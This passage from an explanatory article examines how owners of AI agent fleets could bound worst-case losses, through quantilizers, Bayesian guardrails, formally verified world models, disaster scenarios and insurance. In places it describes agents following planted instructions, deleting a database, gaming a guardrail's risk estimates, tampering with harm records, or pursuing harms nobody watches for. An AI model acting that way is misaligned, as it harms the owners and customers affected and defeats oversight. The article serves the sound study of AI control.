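The guarantee can fail if costs can be negative. Suppose half of the staff's actions have a hidden benefit of $1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of $1,000, so the staff's average cost is zero. The top 1% by score may all come from the harmful half. The quantilizer would then lose $1,000 a task, which exceeds the limit of 100 times the staff's average. Counting only the harms restores the guarantee, but it raises the base cost to $500 a task and the limit to $50,000. *When to use quantilization* shows that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee. The paper treats unlimited effects as the appropriate assumption for fully general, autonomous work.

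### What the guarantee means for a million tasks

The quantilizer's guarantee extends to a fleet because expected costs add even when the costs are correlated. If each task has an expected cost of at most $10, a million tasks have an expected cost of at most $10 million, even if every agent runs on the same model and reads the same misleading message.

Correlated failures can concentrate losses in a single event. Suppose agents perform a million tasks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that costs $100,000. The expected cost is $10 million whether or not the failures are correlated. If the agents fail independently, about 100 tasks go wrong and the total nearly always falls between $7 million and $13 million. If they always fail together, the total is zero in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and $100 billion in the remaining one.

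Markov's inequality gives the tightest bound on the chance of a large loss when only the expected loss is known. If a loss can't be negative, the chance that it reaches *x* is at most its expected value divided by *x*, because otherwise the expected value would be higher.

| Total loss | Largest chance of reaching it |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% |
| $100 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.01% |

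An owner who wants at most a 1% chance of running out of money would therefore need a reserve of $1 billion, 100 times the expected loss. The $10 million is a limit only on the average loss, whereas the 3 MW for the heat pumps on a grid is a limit on the worst case.

Even this ceiling assumes that harms add across tasks. Suppose one agent copies customer records to a shared folder and another makes the folder public. Staff make each of these mistakes independently, once in 1,000 tasks, so the two coincide once in a million. Two quantilizers may each make their mistake 100 times as often, so the two may coincide once in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as with staff, rather than 100 times. With a third agent, the factor could be a million. MIRI notes that Taylor had found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to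 long sequences of decisions, with an efficient algorithm, but it also assumes that harms are independent of one another.

The owner could keep the factor at 100 by ranking whole plans for the fleet and picking from the best 1%, but this would give up nearly all the benefit. If scores follow a bell curve, the best 1% of single actions average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. For plans that cover a million independent tasks, the gain per task is 1,000 times smaller.

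The base distribution plays the role that rated power plays for grid devices, but its cost is hard to measure. A company whose staff have sent 100,000 replies without a disaster can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At $100,000 per disaster, that is $3 a reply instead of 10 cents, and the fleet's limit becomes $300 million. The calculation also needs a maximum cost per disaster, which the software company lacked for its emails.

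A shop with years of refund decisions on file could probably supply a usable base distribution. For agents on the open internet, the record would have to include situations that staff have never faced, such as a day when thousands of incoming messages contain the same planted instruction. Staff would mostly ignore the instruction, but a model trained to imitate them might follow it.

### A committee with one correct member

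*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the risk of harm may be above a threshold. The guardrail doesn't change how the agent chooses what to propose. "Harm" can be any event that either happens or doesn't, so an owner could define it as a loss of more than $1 million.

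Theories of the world may fit the evidence equally well and still predict different risks. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict that an action has a 0.1%, 1% and 20% risk of harm. The weighted average is 2.4%, which is too low by a factor of about eight if the third theory is true. The highest prediction, 20%, can't be too low as long as one of the three theories is right.

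With infinitely many theories, some will predict disaster from any action, so the guardrail has to drop the implausible ones. It ranks the theories by their probability given the evidence so far. A theory stays on the committee if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then

**if α < δ × the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the committee's highest prediction**

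This covers every action at every moment, and the pieces of evidence needn't be independent. The proof works because the true theory produces the evidence, so the evidence seldom counts heavily against it. A relative of Markov's inequality shows that the true theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its starting value. If it started at 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that it never falls below 0.05%. The combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so an *α* just below 0.0005 keeps the true theory on the committee with at least that probability.

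Instead of rated power, the bound depends on the true theory having been among the candidates from the start, with a probability that isn't too small. Suppose a theory's starting probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. A true theory 1,000 bits long would start at about 1 in 10³⁰¹. To be sure of keeping it, the committee would have to admit almost any theory in which the action ends badly. A theory of how people and other agents across the internet will respond to an email would need far more than 1,000 bits.

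Excessive caution was a problem even in a very small test. Bengio and colleagues simulated a game with ten options, whose payoffs depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values. The true combination was always among the 1,024 candidates. A payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. With a small *α*, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little. With *α* close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

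A threshold for each action also doesn't limit the total risk. The game lasted up to 25 rounds, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. If nothing is known about how the risks are related, the owner would need a threshold of 1 in 100 million per action to keep the chance of any harm from a million actions below 1%.

Bengio and colleagues list computing the theories' probabilities as an open problem. They would approximate these probabilities with neural networks, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate. The guardrail also learns from records of harm, which can become unreliable. Until they do, a theory about harm and a theory about *recorded* harm make the same predictions, so earlier evidence doesn't show which is correct. A broad enough set of theories includes both, and the system can then avoid tampering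 with the records if tampering is a harm under the true theory.

### Proof relative to a model of the world

The guardrail is one version of a broader proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which would require quantitative evidence of safety, ideally a proof, before an AI system's output takes effect. In this design, a *world model* predicts the effects of an output, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the predicted effects meet the specification.

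Suppose the software company's agent proposes a code change. The specification could be that no customer record disappears, and the world model could describe the database and what each command does to it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a check, because the verifier can reject any change it can't prove safe. The proof covers every input the program might receive, so neither the number of possible inputs nor a shared trigger weakens it.

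But a safety proof is only as good as its world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, an agent proven safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Strictly, the bound *ε* must hold at each step whatever happened earlier.

| Chance that the model is wrong at a step | Safe for 100 steps | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for 10,000 steps |
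|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A fleet would probably share one world model, so a single error in it could make every agent's verifier classify the same harmful action as safe.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, points out that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered errors in the program, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the failure risk. Dickson also asks how anyone could model whether a chatbot's reply will spread misinformation, when the recipient might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk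 *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because the developer has to show that the world model matches reality.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, which means it gives an outer bound. A heat pump's rating is a similar bound, because "between 0 and 3 kW" is always true and still useful.

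This answer works well for machines but less well for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. If an agent emails someone, a set that is certain to contain the person's real response would include signing a ruinous contract or forwarding the message to a thief. The verifier would then have to reject nearly every email. If the owner leaves out the unlikely responses, the agent can send emails, but the guarantee depends on a guess about human behaviour.

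The reply also recommends monitoring the agent and switching to a simple backup system when events differ from the model's predictions. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still recover after the next few steps. This works for a robot that can stop moving, but sent emails can't be recalled, so the verifier would have to judge them in advance.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. The argument may hold for a deliberate takeover, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a database without an accurate model of what it was doing.

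Writing the specification can be just as hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a coding agent whose objective is a score for each possible future. As an illustration, describing one future in enough detail might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of futures. A narrow rule such as "never delete a customer record" avoids this problem, but an owner would need a great many such rules to cover everything an open-ended agent might do wrong.

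### Where the proofs are being used

Work since 2024 has mostly moved towards systems that people can model well. Dalrymple led a British government programme, Safeguarded AI, that originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the agency that funds the programme, he explained that a plan to develop specialized AI for the task was cancelled because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness.

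In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann moves £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof. She now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers, and she makes cybersecurity the first application. Starting with cybersecurity makes sense because a firewall's designers can write down exactly what it should let through.

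Other researchers are trying to learn world models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that software can check formally, and cites methods for measuring how far a learned model differs from its environment. Such a measurement could supply the *ε* in the formula above, though only for conditions like those in the data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns that a world model that predicts accurately can still be unsafe, because errors in memory, planning or later updates can lead to harmful decisions.

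*Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software through which an agent acts, without modelling the outside world. The guarantees hold regardless of the AI model's goals, provided that every outside effect passes through that software. They can cover the type of an action, its details and the state of the system, but not whether a message is deceptive or manipulative. Such a proof could confirm that the purchasing agents' shared budget works as designed, but not that its charges are high enough.

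## Can scenarios and insurance limits stand in for a worst case?

Scenarios and insurance limits can help an owner decide how much money to hold in reserve, but neither sets an upper bound on harm. A scenario covers only a disaster that somebody has thought of, and a policy limit caps what the insurer pays, however large the damage. Unlike the mathematical methods, they don't require a complete model of the world. Insurers already use them to cover terrorism and nuclear accidents, and are now deciding which losses from AI agents to accept.

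### Estimating the cost of an attack that has never happened

A US government programme requires insurers that cover terrorism to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one scenario quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning. The scenario also specifies the size of the bomb, the wind and the districts in its path. Each insurer's estimate had to include damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims.

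No such attack has ever happened, so the insurers had no past losses to average. But they could still calculate what they would lose, because the scenario was specific and they knew which buildings and employers they covered in those districts. They didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was, which is much harder without past cases.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, with probabilities as well as losses. They divide possible catastrophes into *observed* events, *imagined* events that haven't happened yet, and *unimagined* ones. People who look only at observed events tend to assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible, an error Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Writing scenarios moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

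Under the proposal, one group writes a detailed scenario. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines these estimates with those for observed events, publishes the result and starts on the next scenario.

For a fleet of purchasing agents, a scenario might specify that 400 agents running on one model read the same planted instruction within ten minutes, that each places a $15,000 order, and that the supplier refuses refunds. An underwriter can calculate that these orders cost $6 million, but couldn't calculate a cost from "the agents malfunction." The details also show where someone could intervene, for example by setting a shared budget that would stop most of the orders.

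### A random number of losses of random size

The model behind the proposal is a standard one in insurance. If *n* events happen in a year and cost *Z₁*, *Z₂* and so on, then

**total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ**

The number of events and the cost of each are random. The number follows a Poisson distribution, meaning events arrive independently at a steady average rate. The expected annual loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by their average cost. Carpenter and colleagues' estimator, the *process-knowable risk estimate*, sums this product over every kind of event, observed or imagined.

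The table applies it to a small company that uses agents, with invented figures.

| Event | Status | How often | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent issues a wrong refund | Observed | 20 times a year | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Agent accepts a ruinous contract | Imagined | Once in 20 years | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Agent destroys customer records | Imagined | Once in 50 years | $3 million | $60,000 |

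The estimate is $150,000 a year. A manager who used only the company's records would get $40,000. Carpenter and colleagues allow for such a person noticing some of the imagined risks anyway, which gives

**shortfall = (1 − share noticed) × expected loss from imagined events**

A manager who noticed a quarter of the imagined risk would therefore underestimate the yearly loss by 0.75 × $110,000 = $82,500.

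The records are even more misleading about how much the loss varies. If every event costs exactly the amount shown, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $9,000 for refunds alone and about $480,000 for all three kinds of event. In 93% of years neither of the rare events happens, so the company sees only refunds.

The analysis shows what someone misses by ignoring imagined events, but it can't show that the underwriters' figures are right. If an agent would actually destroy the records once in 500 years, not once in 50, the correct total is $96,000. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses cancel out on average, although there are no real events to check the estimates against. They also argue that separate underwriters can restrain writers who exaggerate, but in their model this depends on assuming that underwriters make smaller errors about larger catastrophes.

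The assumption that events arrive independently is also doubtful. Carpenter and colleagues point out that several attacks may follow quickly once someone discovers a new weakness. An analyst can treat the failure of a whole fleet as one large event, as in the scenario with 400 agents, but only if somebody has already thought of that failure.

### What is missing from the list

The worst case is at least as bad as any scenario that could happen, so the worst such scenario on a list is a lower bound on the worst case. The heat pumps' 3 MW is an upper bound. A grid planner who ignores the energy limits of batteries may overestimate the worst case, while a scenario writer who overlooks an event may underestimate it.

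Leaving out a single event can make the estimated loss far too low. Insurance regulators typically require enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). For the company in the table, that loss is about $3 million. If an event nobody has imagined would cost $50 million and happens once a century on average, the company should prepare to lose about $50 million, even though every figure in the table is correct. It also has a 90% chance of going any given decade without the event.

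Carpenter and colleagues accept that some events will remain unimagined. They recommend that varied teams write the scenarios, since people tend to invent disasters similar to those they already know. A long list of scenarios may also make its users overconfident. An AI system with unintended goals might favour harmful actions that humans hadn't imagined and so weren't watching for. Keeping some scenarios secret could help with this, but then fewer people could improve them.

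Like owners of AI agent fleets, grid operators prepare for a chosen list of credible contingencies, but they can compare that list with an upper bound calculated from the devices' ratings. The owner of a fleet of agents has no such bound, so they can't tell how much their own list leaves out.

### What a policy limit caps

A policy limit is the most an insurer will pay under one policy, usually per year. If an insurer sells policies with a $10 million annual limit to 1,000 companies that use AI agents, it can't owe more than $10 billion under them in a year, even if every company claims at once. The maximum for the heat pumps was calculated the same way, in kilowatts instead of dollars.

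The $10 billion bounds only the insurer's payments. Suppose one company's agents cause $40 million of damage to its customers. The insurer pays $10 million. If the company can pay only another $5 million before it goes bankrupt, the customers bear the remaining $25 million. A lower policy limit would leave the customers worse off without changing the damage. A policy limit takes effect only after the damage is done, whereas Chen's risk budget can block the action that would cause it.

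Even the insurer's own ceiling is reliable only if the insurer knows which of its policies cover AI losses. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was *silent coverage*, in older policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude such losses. One mistake by an agent could lead to claims under a company's cyber, professional liability and directors' policies, each with its own limit.

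Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think the warnings may be overstated and point to AIUC's commercial interest in specialist cover.

### Thousands of claims from one model

Suppose each of the 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in any year. The insurer then pays $100 million a year on average. If the companies' agents fail independently, its once-in-200-years loss is about $190 million. If they all fail together because of a defect in a shared model, its once-in-200-years loss is $10 billion. The insurer then needs about 50 times as much capital for the same average loss, and its customers pay for that capital through their premiums.

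Insurers call this *accumulation risk*. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Many applications can switch to another developer's model, and developers often fix flaws quickly, which provides some protection. For now, insurers mostly rely on limits in the tens of millions of dollars and on *exclusions*, clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy. Some exclude large-scale outages at the companies that supply the models.

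Other exclusions apply to AI more broadly. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusion regimes: 14 products that offer AI cover, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. The researchers found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations.

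| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |

AIUC claimed its policy covered 44 of the 55 threats, while W. R. Berkley's broad exclusion removed coverage for 39. These counts come mainly from marketing material and public filings, so the contracts may cover less than the table suggests.

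None of the products publicly covered the combined losses when one model fails at many companies. An individual policy might pay one company's claim, but the public wording leaves this unclear. Leung and colleagues explain that such a failure breaks three usual conditions for insurance: losses are independent, the largest possible loss is limited, and customers can afford the premium.

The available insurance also doesn't match the incidents people report. A companion study of 3,054 public incidents found none involving model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although seven insurance products claimed to cover it. Only three products claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may be harder to notice than fraud, so the lack of reported incidents doesn't prove it is harmless.

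### Where the $100 billion comes from

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. They base this warning on comparisons with other catastrophes rather than on a particular accident with a probability and an itemized loss. The comparisons include two imagined cyberattacks, one involving hidden malicious code, from a 2014 Cambridge study, and one on the US power grid, from a 2015 study published with Lloyd's of London.

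The other main comparison is with the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks cost the US about $150 billion in total, in 2026 dollars, of which only $56 billion came from lost lives and property. Fear reduced spending, and the sudden withdrawal of terrorism insurance held up flights and construction projects until the government intervened.

At the same ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would cost about $270 billion in total, far less than several trillion. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster could be worse because so much US growth now depends on AI investment. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish the size of the loss. Rosanes describes the $100 billion as a risk scenario, not a forecast, and Trout and colleagues call for formal scenarios with estimated maximum losses.

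### Who pays above the limit?

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. For larger losses they suggest a *government backstop*, in which the state pays above a certain level. Their main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which divides the cost of a US nuclear accident into three layers:

- Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million.
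- The nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion.
- The government covers the rest.

The second layer gives each nuclear company a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could similarly jointly own an insurer, and that the government could demand security measures and transparency in return for covering the top layer. They are less positive about the terrorism backstop that followed the 2001 attacks. It brought insurers back into the market, but there is evidence that it created *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost.

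Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to be the last of six possible arrangements to appear, because no AI disaster has yet created enough political pressure for one. Another option is the catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a defined event happens. Nobody has agreed on what that event should be for AI, since the length of an outage may be a poor guide to insured losses. Companies can already reduce the accumulation itself by spreading their work across several developers' models.

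A backstop shifts losses above some level to taxpayers but does not cap them. It could still reduce total harm if it kept insurers from suddenly withdrawing coverage, as they did in 2001.

### Can insurers make accidents rarer?

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. They can require tests and audits, charge careful companies less, and refuse to cover careless ones. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Rune Kvist of AIUC argued that this pressure could work where regulation is hard to get right and developers weaken their voluntary promises.

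There is some historical support for this. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and anaesthetists set up a project to study past claims and develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15 to 25% less for insurance. The death rate from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably contributed too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurance. The average payment per successful claim nonetheless rose over a similar period.

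Learning from claims may be harder with AI agents. Trout and colleagues note that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters, while agents' abilities change within months. They therefore recommend frequent testing instead of an annual questionnaire. They also cite evidence from cyber insurance that insurers and their customers sometimes keep investigation findings secret to avoid lawsuits, which stops others from learning from the accident.

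Policy limits weaken the incentive as well. An insurer with a $10 million limit pays the same for a $100 million accident as for a $1 billion one, so it gains from making either accident less likely but not from reducing a $1 billion accident to a $100 million one. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims of those harms wouldn't have to prove negligence. These rules would make it easier for victims to recover money, but a company still couldn't pay more than its insurance and assets combined.
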